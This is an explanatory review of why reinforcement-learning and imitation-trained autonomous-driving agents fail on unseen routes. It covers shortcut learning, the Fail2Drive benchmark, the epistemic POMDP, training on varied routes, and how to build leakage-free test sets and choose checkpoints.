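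The researchers then put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one path to the other. Its score dropped sharply because it could no longer choose the correct goal. The maze and the goals hadn't changed, and both paths had been available throughout training. The researchers call the cause "policy confounding", because the agent's own policy creates the misleading link between location and colour. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, distinguishes it from failure in a new environment and from similar errors in imitation learning, where the agent doesn't help create the false link.

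Observations centred on the car make it harder for an agent to recognise a route. A policy that receives only its distance from the lane centre and the direction of the next waypoint can't tell where it is in town. This may explain why the RL agent with waypoint inputs kept most of its success in a new town, but nobody trained the same agent with map coordinates for comparison. The room robot may have done so badly from shifted positions because, as the researchers suspected, it recognised its paths by sight.

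Even car-centred observations can contain misleading clues. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated PlanT 2.0's car in four situations where oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pass an obstacle. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the agent's planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. PDM-Lite, the driver in the training recordings, only starts to turn out when the road is clear, so in those recordings a turned car almost always meant a clear road.

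### The same street with a different obstacle

The best measurements of such shortcuts in driving come from *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026), which uses 100 pairs of short CARLA routes in Town 13, with an average length of 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting point, traffic and goal. One contains a standard CARLA situation or an ordinary stretch of road. The other introduces a change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or an animal where there would normally be a pedestrian. Apart from random variation, a difference in scores therefore reflects that change. Each agent ran with three seeds to reduce the variation.

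Fail2Drive tests new objects and events, not new paths, and all seven of its learned agents were trained by imitation. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the expert programs that most of them copied. Some learned from PDM-Lite and others from Think2Drive. Think2Drive was itself trained by RL, but the agents that copied its recorded drives still learned by imitation.

| Agent | Expert it copied | Main observations | Success, familiar (%) | Success, changed (%) | Relative change (%) |
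|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Think2Drive | one camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7 |
| UniAD | Think2Drive | six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0 |
| Orion | Think2Drive | six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5 |
| HiP-AD | Think2Drive | six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8 |
| SimLingo | PDM-Lite | one camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6 |
| TF++ | PDM-Lite | camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | PDM-Lite | exact object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8 |
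| PDMLite-F2D | none (hand-written rules) | exact simulator data | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8 |

The seven learned agents' average success rate fell from 63% on familiar routes to 48% on unseen ones. The average drop was 22.8% relative to each agent's success rate on familiar routes.

PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate of the learned agents on familiar routes and the largest relative drop on unseen ones. Poor perception can't explain the drop, because the simulator gave the agent the exact position of every object.

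The type of change mattered a lot. For each type, Gerstenecker and colleagues combined driving score D and success rate S into a harmonic mean, 2DS / (D + S), which is zero if either is zero. The table gives the average change in this mean for the four strongest agents, HiP-AD, SimLingo, TF++ and PlanT 2.0.

| What the changed route tests | Example | Average change in combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|
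| Ignoring something irrelevant | construction site beside the road | −4.4 |
| Slowing or stopping for an unfamiliar cause | deer crossing the road | −7.2 |
| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle | car parked at an odd angle | −33.6 |
| Behavior rare in the training data | road completely blocked | −53.6 |

Relative changes can be misleading when an agent's original score is low. UniAD's combined score for steering around obstacles rose by 84% on the changed routes, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100.

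In the blocked-road test, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road, and the agent has to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%. TF++'s score fell the least of the four agents' scores, by 26.7%, but it still didn't stop reliably. In one run, TF++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed, so the failure came after perception.

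In another test, a large wall blocks the road. The wall shows a life-size photograph of a road in four of the five versions and is plain brick in the fifth. All four agents fell from a combined score of about 100 to zero. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photograph and identified a car in it. TF++ crashed too, although its lidar measures distance and a photograph has no depth. A combined score of zero means no agent succeeded at the brick wall either, so the deceptive pictures can't be the only cause.

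The construction sites give the strongest evidence of shortcuts, because the researchers could remove one part at a time. Without the traffic cones, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero, even though a large warning sign still stood in its lane. Removing the sign instead cut TF++'s score from 33 to zero and SimLingo's from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line that it could have passed without steering. It seems to change lanes for small objects placed like cones rather than for whatever is in the way.

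Some lost points came from mistakes that weren't dangerous. When snow or stickers covered part of a stop sign, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of runs. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far before the line, which CARLA penalises. But its mistakes were dangerous when pedestrians walked along its lane, and it collided in 87% of those runs. Its written descriptions of the scene often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

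The rule-based expert, PDM-Lite, lost only 1.8%, which shows that the changed routes can be driven. But the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new situations before testing it, whereas the learned agents had no such preparation and the benchmark forbids training on the new scenarios. The result therefore doesn't show that hand-written rules generalise better.

Fail2Drive shows that changing an object or event can make these imitation agents fail on a stretch of road they could otherwise handle. Its 100 pairs are spread over 17 kinds of situation, so the overall drop is more reliable than the result for any single kind. The maze experiments make it plausible that RL agents learn similar shortcuts in traffic, but this is an inference. Concluding that shortcuts cause failures on new paths requires a further inference, because the path never changed within a pair.

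### Situations the agent no longer visits

An RL agent learns from the situations that its own driving leads to. A mistake in a given situation lowers its total reward roughly in proportion to the share of training steps the agent spends there, so training never corrects mistakes in situations the agent doesn't encounter.

On an unfamiliar bend, a small error can quickly take the car into a position the agent has not practised. At 50 km/h, a car heading two degrees off course drifts sideways at about half a metre per second. A car 1.84 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would reach the edge in about 1.7 seconds. An agent that makes ten decisions per second has about 17 chances to correct its course in that time, each from a position less like the ones it has practised. If its training episodes ended at the lane edge, it has never learned to return from beyond it.

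Early in training, an RL agent drives badly and visits many unusual positions, but it may later forget what it learned there. In the mazes that Suau and colleagues built, PPO's score on the altered version rose at first, then fell once the agent had settled on a path. PPO learns only from recent experience. DQN, an RL algorithm that also learns from stored past experience, continued to do well in the altered mazes when it could store 100,000 steps. When it could store only 10,000, its score in the ice maze fell too, because the stored steps soon came almost entirely from the preferred paths.

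When Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of the PPO agent's actions in the ice maze with random ones during training, its score there no longer declined. This wasn't enough in another maze, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door. These are small grid worlds, and the researchers make no claim about how common the problem is in realistic settings.

PlanT 2.0 gives a driving example, though its agent learned by imitation. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the agent. The arrangement of parked cars is so distinctive that the agent learned to brake before anything moved. CARLA times the parked car's move according to the agent's speed, so braking early delays the move and brings the agent closer to the car than PDM-Lite, the expert it imitated, ever was. This put the agent in a situation missing from its training data. At distances under 6 metres, it planned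 to drive on at 36 km/h, and it hit the car.

Gerstenecker and colleagues also saw the agent accelerate after collisions, often into further ones, because the recordings contained only successful drives. An RL agent whose training episodes end at the first crash would likewise have no experience of driving after one.

However, the RL driving agent CaRL coped with small random errors in steering and acceleration much better than an imitation-trained planner did. Limited state coverage therefore explains the failures of RL drivers on new routes less well than those of imitation drivers, unless the new road leads to mistakes that the agent never made in training.

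### Familiar parts in new combinations

A training set can include every element of a new route without including that combination of them. Suppose roads come in five shapes, with six kinds of obstacle, four kinds of weather and three levels of traffic. That makes 5 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 360 combinations. Forty training routes with one combination each could include every shape and every obstacle several times, but at least 320 combinations would still be new.

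*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Like Driving Policies in Collision Avoidance Tasks* (Emuna, Borowsky and Biess, 2020) trained a PPO agent on a 4.7-kilometre circuit with two lanes, straight and curved sections, and 17 barriers. The agent earned more reward the more closely it matched an experienced driver's speed and position, and lost 100 points for hitting a barrier or leaving the road. Its observations included the distances to the road edges and the nearest barriers, but no camera images or map coordinates, so it couldn't look up its place on the circuit directly.

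The researchers then tested the agent on a new road 3.14 kilometres long, with barriers placed at regular intervals, at random, and in groups of two to four. It could generally steer around them, but it failed where they stood on sharp curves. It had met both curves and barriers in training, but never barriers on sharp curves.

The test by Emuna and colleagues is the most direct evidence from an RL driver in this section, but it is weak. They call it an initial test and give no failure rates. A barrier on a sharp curve is also harder to avoid, because the car is already using some of its grip and steering to stay on the road. They would have needed a second agent, trained with barriers on sharp curves, to separate the effect of this difficulty from the effect of novelty.

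Fail2Drive includes a similar test, in which a pedestrian steps out while the car is passing a construction site. CARLA's standard situations include both pedestrians and construction sites, but the training data has no case where the car must stop while passing a site. This test belongs to the category with the 53.6% drop, but the published results don't report it separately.

### When the agent can't tell which environment it is in

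The explanations so far concern agents that learned the wrong thing from their training routes. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that even a policy that solves the training routes perfectly can be the wrong one for new routes.

Suppose an agent trains on two routes, each with a broken-down lorry in the road. On route 1 the way past is on the left, and the house beside the lorry is red. On route 2 the way past is on the right, and the house is white. The agent can't see past the lorry, but it can use the colour of the house to choose a side, and it learns to pass perfectly on both routes. On a new route, the house is grey. The agent's training experience is equally consistent with this road being like route 1 or like route 2.

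Passing safely earns 1 point, a crash costs 2, and waiting earns nothing.

| Action | Road is like route 1 | Road is like route 2 | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Pass on the right | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is the best choice on the new road but not on either training route, so an agent trained to maximise reward on them learns never to wait. If p is the probability that the road is like route 1, passing on the left has an expected reward of p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, so it is worth trying only when p is above two thirds. Ghosh and colleagues use the same pattern of rewards to prove that the best policy under uncertainty can consist entirely of actions that are wrong in every environment the agent considers possible.

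Their name for this situation is the "epistemic POMDP". A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent's observations don't reveal everything that matters. "Epistemic" means that the missing information is due to limited training. A grey house might tell a better-trained agent exactly which way to go. In formal terms, the agent's expected reward in a new place is a weighted average:

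expected reward = Σₘ P(m | training data) · R(policy, m)

Here m is one possible version of the environment, and P is the probability of that version given what the agent saw in training. The agent has to choose a single policy without knowing which m is true. It can often do better by using what it observes during the episode, for example by edging out to look past the lorry. Standard training gives it no reason to learn this, because on every training route it can already tell what to do from the colour of the house.

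To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent to name the item of clothing in a picture, with up to 20 tries and a penalty for each wrong guess. When its first guess on a new picture was wrong, the agent repeated that guess until it ran out of tries. A version that ruled out its wrong guesses did just as well in training and much better on new pictures.

They also trained PPO on only 50 levels of a maze game. Its reward on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started with. Their method trains four policies on overlapping sets of levels and penalises each for disagreeing with the group, so that a policy can't rely too heavily on features of its own levels. This method avoided the decline, and with 200 training levels it beat PPO on new levels in three of four games.

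Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can fail badly, because an agent should try alternatives only where it is uncertain. This is compatible with the results of Suau and colleagues, who found that random actions worked in one maze but fell short in another.

The blocked roads in Fail2Drive partly resemble the lorry example. In CARLA's standard situations, a car can always get past an obstacle eventually, so the training recordings give an agent little reason to wait for a road to reopen. But the agents tested in Fail2Drive could detect that the whole road was blocked, and PlanT 2.0 had the exact positions, so they needed a better grasp of free space more than a better way to handle uncertainty. The 2021 paper supports its epistemic POMDP argument with proofs and with experiments on images and simple games, none of which involved driving.

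## How far does training on more varied routes close the gap?

An agent can memorise ten routes, but with thousands it earns more reward by learning to drive, so more training routes should narrow the generalisation gap. They nearly close it when the held-out routes come from the same source as the training routes, but the improvement carries over much less reliably to routes from a different source.

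### A thousand generated maps

In 2020, CARLA had only about ten towns, all designed by hand, which was too few to test properly whether training on more varied routes closes the gap. *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* introduced PGDrive, which generates maps from seven types of road block: straights, curves, ramps, forks, roundabouts, T-junctions and four-way junctions. Each block has adjustable features, such as length, curvature and number of lanes, and one or more "sockets", short stretches of road where another block can attach.

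PGDrive builds a map in five steps:

1. It picks a block type at random and gives the block random features.
2. It picks a socket on the new block and one on the existing map, then turns the block so that the two line up.
3. If the new block would cross a road that is already there, PGDrive discards it and tries another.
4. After a set number of failed tries, it removes the last block it placed and continues from there.
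5. It stops when the map has the required number of blocks, then adds traffic.

A single number, the seed, determines all the random choices, so the same seed always produces the same map and traffic. The researchers kept test maps out of training by using different seeds for the two sets.

The researchers made seven training sets, ranging from one map to 1,000. They trained agents on each set with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and encourages the agent to keep its actions varied. They repeated every experiment five times and tested all agents on the same held-out maps, measuring the rates of success, crashes and driving off the road separately.

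Agents trained on a single map did well on that map but far worse on the test maps. With more training maps, success on the test maps rose and both failure rates fell, until test results matched training results. Li and colleagues later repeated the experiment in MetaDrive and found the same pattern. Both papers plot the rates as curves without listing the values.

The improvement seems to come from the variety of maps rather than extra practice. The training limit was 10 million steps for PPO and 1 million for SAC, regardless of the number of maps. An agent trained on 1,000 maps therefore had about a thousandth as much practice on each map as an agent trained on one, yet it did better on new maps.

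As the researchers added maps, performance fell on the training maps and rose on the test maps. The gap therefore shrank by more than the agents improved on new maps.

### Crashes on new maps

A second PGDrive experiment scattered obstacles through the traffic, and each crash added 1 to a running cost instead of ending the episode. With few training maps, agents had a low cost in training but a high cost in testing, so the training figures alone would have made these agents look safe. Training on more maps lowered the test cost.

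The researchers also compared two ways of discouraging crashes. The first, reward shaping, subtracts a fixed penalty for each crash. The second, the Lagrangian method, sets a limit on the average cost and adjusts the penalty during training:

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0 of: E[ R(τ) − λ · (C(τ) − d) ]

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy and τ is one episode. R is the total reward in that episode, C is its total cost, d is the cost limit (3 in this experiment) and E is the average over episodes. The multiplier λ sets how heavily cost counts against reward. Training adjusts θ to increase the expression and λ to decrease it.

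Suppose the average cost is 5. Then C − d is 2, so raising λ makes the expression smaller. The penalty for crashing rises, and the policy shifts towards more careful driving. If the average cost drops to 2, C − d is −1 and the penalty falls again, which lets the agent take more risks to earn reward. With reward shaping, someone has to guess the right penalty in advance.

The Lagrangian method cut the test cost by about half. Its weakness is that C comes from the training maps, so an agent that has memorised the obstacles' positions can stay under the limit there. The penalty for crashing then falls, even if the agent would crash often on other maps.

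Li and colleagues give exact figures for a similar experiment in MetaDrive, where the cost rises by 1 for every time step with a collision. The table shows the agents' test results after 500,000 training steps.

| RL algorithm | Crash penalty | Success in testing (%) | Cost per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Fixed | 80.1 | 3.38 |
| SAC | Lagrangian | 71.4 | 1.90 |
| PPO | Fixed | 20.7 | 3.33 |
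| PPO | Lagrangian | 47.7 | 1.82 |

The Lagrangian method reduced the cost by about 45% with either algorithm. The SAC agent's success rate fell by almost 9 percentage points, while the PPO agent's more than doubled. However, the cost limit in these runs was 1, and both agents exceeded it by more than 80% in testing, although the SAC agent had kept to it during training.

An agent trained to imitate 36,000 steps of human driving had a lower cost per episode (1.00) than any of these, but it completed only 1% of its routes.

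### Ten thousand recorded scenes

Real roads are more irregular than anything PGDrive can assemble. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the effect of training variety, using recorded Waymo scenes. They trained agents through self-play on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 scenes, then tested each agent on 10,000 scenes it hadn't trained on.

With 10,000 training scenes, any remaining gap between training and test results was small enough to be due to chance. Agents trained on that many scenes reached 99.81% of their goals in the held-out scenes and rarely collided or left the road. Cornelisse and colleagues give exact figures only for this training size and plot the results for the other three. Training on 100,000 scenes could not have helped much, because the agents' scores were already nearly perfect.

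These are very good results, but the task is short and simple. Each scene lasts nine seconds and has no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. The goal is wherever the recorded driver ended up, so it is never more than nine seconds' drive away. Some cars start right next to their goals and only need to stay put. Without those cars, the success rate on the training scenes falls from 99.84% to 99.40%, and the off-road rate rises from 0.26% to 0.6%.

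The training and test scenes also come from the same dataset, so most test scenes probably resemble many of the training scenes. Even so, 896 of the 10,000 test scenes contained at least one failure. Collisions were most common at busy junctions, on fast highways and in crowded scenes. Roundabouts made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates. Cars left the road more often on unusual layouts such as tight corners, narrow lane entries and car parks. The researchers estimate that the agents crash about once every 30 minutes of driving.

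Cornelisse and colleagues moved the goals behind the cars in 13 of the test scenes to test something the dataset rarely contains. In the training data, fewer than 2% of cars make a U-turn or drive in reverse, and most of those reversing are leaving a parking space.

| Goals in the 13 scenes | Reached (%) | Collided (%) | Left the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Moved behind the car | 53.5 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

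Only 27 cars took part, so the percentages are rough, but the drop is far too large to be chance. The 10,000 training scenes varied widely in roads and traffic but offered almost no variety in this manoeuvre. Within 15 minutes of further training on the same 13 scenes, the agents reached every goal. Engineers can evidently fix a known weakness quickly, but success on scenes the agents had just practised doesn't show that they could turn around elsewhere.

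### CaRL's training routes

Agents that drive longer routes with staged hazards need a different source of training routes. Jaeger and colleagues had only a few hand-placed hazards for training CaRL in CARLA, and they expected that repeating these many times would lead to overfitting. So they wrote a program that builds a kilometre-long route from a random point on the map, adding one metre at a time and choosing a random direction at each junction. The program then tries to place a random hazard about every 100 metres and rejects any that CARLA can't set up.

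CaRL's average driving score rose from 31 with 10 million training steps to 64 with 300 million, and the share of the route distance it completed rose from 63% to 82%. This improvement can't be attributed to route variety alone, because the longer run also used much larger batches of experience for each update, and the researchers didn't vary the number of routes separately.

The score of 64 also doesn't show how well the agent drives in new towns. CaRL trained in Towns 1 to 7 and Town 10, and its 36 test routes were all in Towns 1 to 6. Jaeger and colleagues say they haven't investigated how it performs in other towns. They also retrained Roach, an earlier RL agent from another research team, which scored 22 on the same routes, while the rule-based PDM-Lite scored 73.

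Most of CaRL's remaining infractions happen when another car runs a red light and hits CaRL from behind, or when CaRL takes a wrong turn, most often by missing a highway exit. CARLA counts the rear-end collisions as CaRL's fault.

The missed exits come at least partly from the directions CaRL receives. In an earlier version, the agent's bird's-eye image showed the whole planned route as a line, which the agent followed closely even where the line changed lanes into another car's path. The researchers then drew the route only inside junctions, so that the agent could choose its own lane elsewhere, and gave it a wider view of the road. Vehicle collisions fell by about a third, but wrong turns became common, and route completion dropped from 94% to 63%. The 300-million-step run recovered more than half of that loss, so more training can evidently make up for some of the missing directions, but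 so far not all of them.

Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL on 269,075 recorded nuPlan scenes, each 15 seconds long. Its score still dropped by about 21 points when Canevaro and colleagues tested it on crowded streets in new cities.

### From Waymo's scenes to nuPlan's

If training on varied routes helps agents drive in new places, an agent trained on a more varied dataset should perform better on another dataset. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested this with 5,000 training scenes from Waymo and 5,000 from nuPlan's Boston recordings. They replayed the scenes in MetaDrive and tested every agent on 1,000 held-out scenes from each dataset, with no further training.

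The experiments used five RL algorithms designed to limit a safety cost, including a Lagrangian version of PPO. Each was trained with and without an extra network that predicts how soon the agent will next collide or leave the road. This gave ten kinds of agent per dataset, and the table averages their results.

| Trained on | Tested on | Success (%) | Left the road (%) | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
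| Waymo | Waymo | 84.7 | 18.3 | 1.69 |
| nuPlan | Waymo | 72.1 | 30.0 | 3.44 |
| nuPlan | nuPlan | 74.7 | 18.5 | 2.60 |
| Waymo | nuPlan | 68.0 | 11.8 | 3.25 |

The success and off-road rates can add up to more than 100%, so some agents must have left the road and still reached their destinations.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that agents trained on Waymo's more varied scenes transfer better than those trained on nuPlan. Comparing agents on the same test scenes supports this. On Waymo's scenes, agents trained on nuPlan succeeded 12.6 points less often than those trained on Waymo and left the road much more often. On nuPlan's scenes, agents trained on Waymo succeeded only 6.7 points less often than those trained on nuPlan, and they left the road less often. Their average safety cost was higher, but one kind of agent accounts for the whole difference.

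The usual generalisation gap, the drop in success rate when agents move to another dataset, is misleading here because the two test sets aren't equally hard. The Waymo agents' success rate fell by 16.7 points on nuPlan, while the nuPlan agents' rate fell by only 2.6 points on Waymo, which makes the nuPlan agents seem to generalise better. But agents from both datasets, taken together, did worse on nuPlan's scenes, so moving there lowers the score for reasons unrelated to training. Comparing agents on the same scenes avoids this problem.

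In one exception, the OnCRPO agent trained on nuPlan succeeded in 90% of Waymo scenes, compared with 82% for the OnCRPO agent trained on Waymo. But the nuPlan-trained agent's safety cost was almost three times as high, at 7.61 against 2.61. The extra prediction network didn't reliably help with transfer either. It raised average success from 71.4% to 72.8% for agents moving to Waymo but lowered it from 70.0% to 66.0% for agents moving to nuPlan.

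It is also unclear whether variety made the Waymo agents transfer better. Keswani and Bhattacharyya call the Waymo scenes more diverse because they have more vehicles on average (85 against 52), longer drives (130 metres against 90) and more intersections. But these averages measure how busy and long the scenes are, not how much they differ from one another. The nuPlan scenes also had almost twice as many pedestrians. The Waymo agents may have transferred better because they trained on harder scenes, or because nuPlan's scenes all came from one city.

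### What has to vary

Having more training routes helps less if they all lack the same feature. In another PGDrive experiment, one agent trained on 100 maps of three blocks each and another on 300 maps of one block each, so both had 300 blocks in total. Both learned to drive their training maps well, but the agent that had trained on joined blocks did better on new three-block maps.

The other agent had trained on every type of block separately but never on combinations, such as a roundabout leading straight into a ramp, and this training didn't prepare it for maps that joined blocks together. Route length probably explains part of its trouble, since an agent that completes 95% of single blocks would complete only about 86% of three-block maps, even if the joins added no difficulty.

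Traffic needs to vary as well. The PGDrive researchers trained one agent with a fixed density of one vehicle per 100 metres of lane, and another with densities from zero to four times that. They then tested both at a range of densities, including five and six times the fixed level, which neither had experienced. The agent trained on varied traffic did better at every density tested. But it had also practised in much denser traffic, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of denser traffic.

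Putting many road types on one map is an easier way to add variety, but it has worked less well. In *Comprehensive Training and Evaluation on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving*, Dong, Datema and colleagues (2023) built a map with two highway merges, two four-way intersections, two roundabouts and several straight roads. They trained agents on it with DQN and with TRPO, an RL algorithm closely related to PPO, and compared them with agents trained only on the road type being tested.

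| Test road | DQN, combined map: collisions (%) | DQN, trained on this road type (%) | TRPO, combined map: collisions (%) | TRPO, trained on this road type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 30 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Intersection | 52 | 49 | 51 | 19 |
| Roundabout | 79 | 68 | 76 | 62 |
| Racetrack | 92 | 84 | 82 | 29 |

The two agents collided in only 7% and 9% of runs on the combined map, where they had trained. They also did well on the separate merge, but collided in more than three quarters of runs on the separate roundabout, even though their training map had two roundabouts. Training on a single map meant that they practised only those two. The specialists also found the separate roundabout hard. Each model had only ten test runs, so the smaller differences in the table are unreliable.

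The agents trained on the combined map stayed in lane almost all the time on the racetrack, which was new to them, but still collided with other cars in most runs. Their ability to avoid other cars had not carried over from training.

The mix of training situations may also affect how a policy fails. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) describes three copies of one policy that were then trained on different mixes of situations. In the same test situation, the policy trained with the most intense interaction between vehicles drove into a narrow gap and collided. The policy trained in the lightest traffic avoided the other car but steered too hard and left the road, perhaps because it had little practice at recovering near the edge. The third slowed down early and finished. The paper presents these as examples and doesn't claim that any single feature of the training mix caused the difference.

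### Held-out maps from the same generator

The MetaDrive generator builds every map from the same seven block types, so a new seed gives a new map but not a new kind of situation. There are only 343 possible sequences of three blocks (7 × 7 × 7). If all were equally likely, 1,000 random three-block maps would include about 95% of them, and most held-out maps would repeat a familiar sequence with different lengths and curves. A high score on held-out maps shows that an agent hasn't just memorised particular maps, but it doesn't show how the agent would react to a pedestrian or a cyclist, because the generator doesn't produce either.

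Li and colleagues trained agents on generated maps and tested them on 100 Waymo cases recorded on real roads. Training on more generated maps did not improve the agents' performance on these cases, though it had greatly improved their performance on held-out generated maps.

They then kept the number of training cases at 100 and varied only how many were recorded, from none to all. As the share of recorded cases rose, success on the recorded test cases also rose, although success in training fell because the recorded cases were harder. Adding more generated maps had not produced this improvement on the test cases. The finding fits with Wang and colleagues' results, in which agents improved most in a new city when they practised on that city's map.

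Training on many varied routes also can't teach agents a rule that the reward leaves out. The agents that Sisask and colleagues trained on the map of Tartu did worse in CARLA and on Waymo scenes than Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system. The researchers trace the difference to specific faults, including agents that exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Gigaflow had an advantage in CARLA because, as Jaeger and colleagues note, it uses CARLA's own maps. But more maps alone wouldn't have taught the Tartu agents to stop at stop signs.

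## How should a test on held-out routes be built, and how many runs does it need?

The design of a held-out test depends on the claim it has to support. A taxi company that serves one city needs to know whether its agent can reach new addresses there, so new start-and-goal pairs on that city's map are enough. To show that an agent can drive in any town, researchers have to keep whole towns out of training. Jaeger and colleagues tested their RL agent, CaRL, on two benchmarks, Longest6 v2 in CARLA and Val14 in nuPlan. They call both "level 4" tests, which allow training in the test town, as opposed to "level 5" tests in new towns. On the car industry's scale, a level 4 car drives itself within a limited area and a level 5 car drives itself anywhere.

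Seen and unseen routes should differ only in the kind of novelty being tested. If the new town also has rain and twice the traffic, nobody can tell which change lowered the score.

### Keeping the test roads out of training

Researchers should divide the roads before they create any routes, because an unseen start-and-goal pair can lie entirely on familiar streets. In the imaginary town with nine junctions, they could reserve the third avenue, which runs from A3 through B3 to C3:

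1. List the stretches of road that each possible route uses.
2. Remove every route that touches the third avenue from the training set. If training picks starts and goals at random, the program has to check each path before the agent drives it.
3. Build test routes that include the third avenue, and report how much of each one the agent has already driven. A route from A2 to C3 through A3 and B3 has three stretches, and only the first can be familiar, so the overlap is at most a third.

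In self-play, every car has to stay off the reserved roads.

Recorded drives also need to be split carefully, because two clips from one drive may show the same street seconds apart. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) put roughly the first 70% of each recording into the training set and the rest into the validation set. As Kieto points out, this tests the agent on new moments from routes it has already seen, so the results can show how well the network fits the data but not how well the agent drives on other routes.

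Holding out a whole town is simpler, but CARLA has few towns. The route generator in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) can produce over 100,000 combinations of route and staged situation, enough to divide between training and testing. But the generator uses CARLA's existing maps, so it adds no towns.

### Leakage in CARLA benchmarks

Leakage occurs when the training data contain something that readers of the test results assume is new. Longest6, a popular set of 36 CARLA routes, is a clear example. According to *DiffE2E* (2025), it consists of the six longest routes in each of six towns, taken from CARLA's 76 official training routes. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls it a training benchmark because agents are tested on the same routes and in the same towns as in their training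 environment.

Leakage is harder to spot in *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which has 10,000 training clips covering 44 kinds of situation, such as a parked car pulling out. The 220 test routes cover the same 44 situations, with five short routes for each, in various places and weather. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, note that agents train in Town 12, which is also in the test, and conclude that Bench2Drive isn't a strict test of driving in unseen towns. MindDrive's researchers apparently also trained it on some of the test routes.

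Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2 are both still in use. *CLEAR*, an RL paper from July 2026, lists them among its benchmarks. Their rules allow this kind of training, but a high score on them is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in new towns. Other benchmarks forbid it, and *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, a 2024 guide for researchers and reviewers, includes training on validation towns among the errors found in published work.

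Whether a town is unseen depends on where the agent trained. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) describes the Town05 benchmark as having ten short and ten long routes in CARLA's Town 5. These routes would be new to an agent trained only in Towns 1 to 4, but not to the RL agent in *CORAL*, which trained in Town 5. A paper therefore has to list both its training and test towns.

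In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained imitation agents in Towns 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10 and tested them on 16 routes in the held-out Towns 2 and 5.

The choice of town can greatly affect collision rates. Koran and colleagues ran TF++, an imitation agent, on CARLA's official routes in Town 12, where it had trained, and Town 13, where it hadn't. The agent hit other vehicles 1.21 times per kilometre in Town 12 and 1.63 times in Town 13. Collisions with pedestrians rose from 0.03 to 0.20 per kilometre. Both rates may be higher in Town 13 because it is a harder town, rather than because the agent hadn't trained there.

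Rules such as Fail2Drive's ban on training with its test material can prevent some leakage. But Fail2Drive allows agents that start from large pretrained models, because tracing everything such a model was trained on is impractical.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers save copies of a policy, called checkpoints, during training and later choose one. If they choose the one with the best test score, the test set becomes part of training. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80%, and each drives 100 test routes. The best of the ten will typically score about 86% by chance alone. Researchers therefore need a validation set for choosing the checkpoint and a separate test set that they use once, at the end.

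Klingner, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, studied which validation routes work best. They trained an imitation agent in seven CARLA towns. After every fifth pass through the data, they tested a checkpoint on ten long routes in Town 5, which was new to the agent. In one training run, the driving score on these routes varied between about 5 and 35 and hadn't settled by the end.

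They then worked out which checkpoint they would have chosen using each set of validation routes. "Tiny" routes have one junction or turn and are usually under 100 metres, short ones are typically 300 to 500 metres, and long ones are over a kilometre. The table shows the test scores of the chosen checkpoints, averaged over four training runs.

| Basis for choosing the checkpoint | Validation time per checkpoint (hours) | Average test driving score |
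|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | none | 17.1 |
| Lowest error on recorded data | not given | 17.5 |
| 6 long routes | 2.5 | 15.6 |
| 80 tiny routes | 2.5 | 18.4 |
| 11 short routes | 2.5 | 22.9 |
| 160 tiny routes | 5 | 21.5 |
| 22 short routes | 5 | 23.0 |
| 12 long routes | 5 | 27.1 |

Choosing a checkpoint by its error on recorded data was hardly better than taking the last one. Choosing by results on six long routes was worse than either, because one blocked car can change a six-route average a lot. Klingner and colleagues recommend many long routes for teams with plenty of computing power and a medium-sized set of short routes for other teams. The comparison used only four training runs, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

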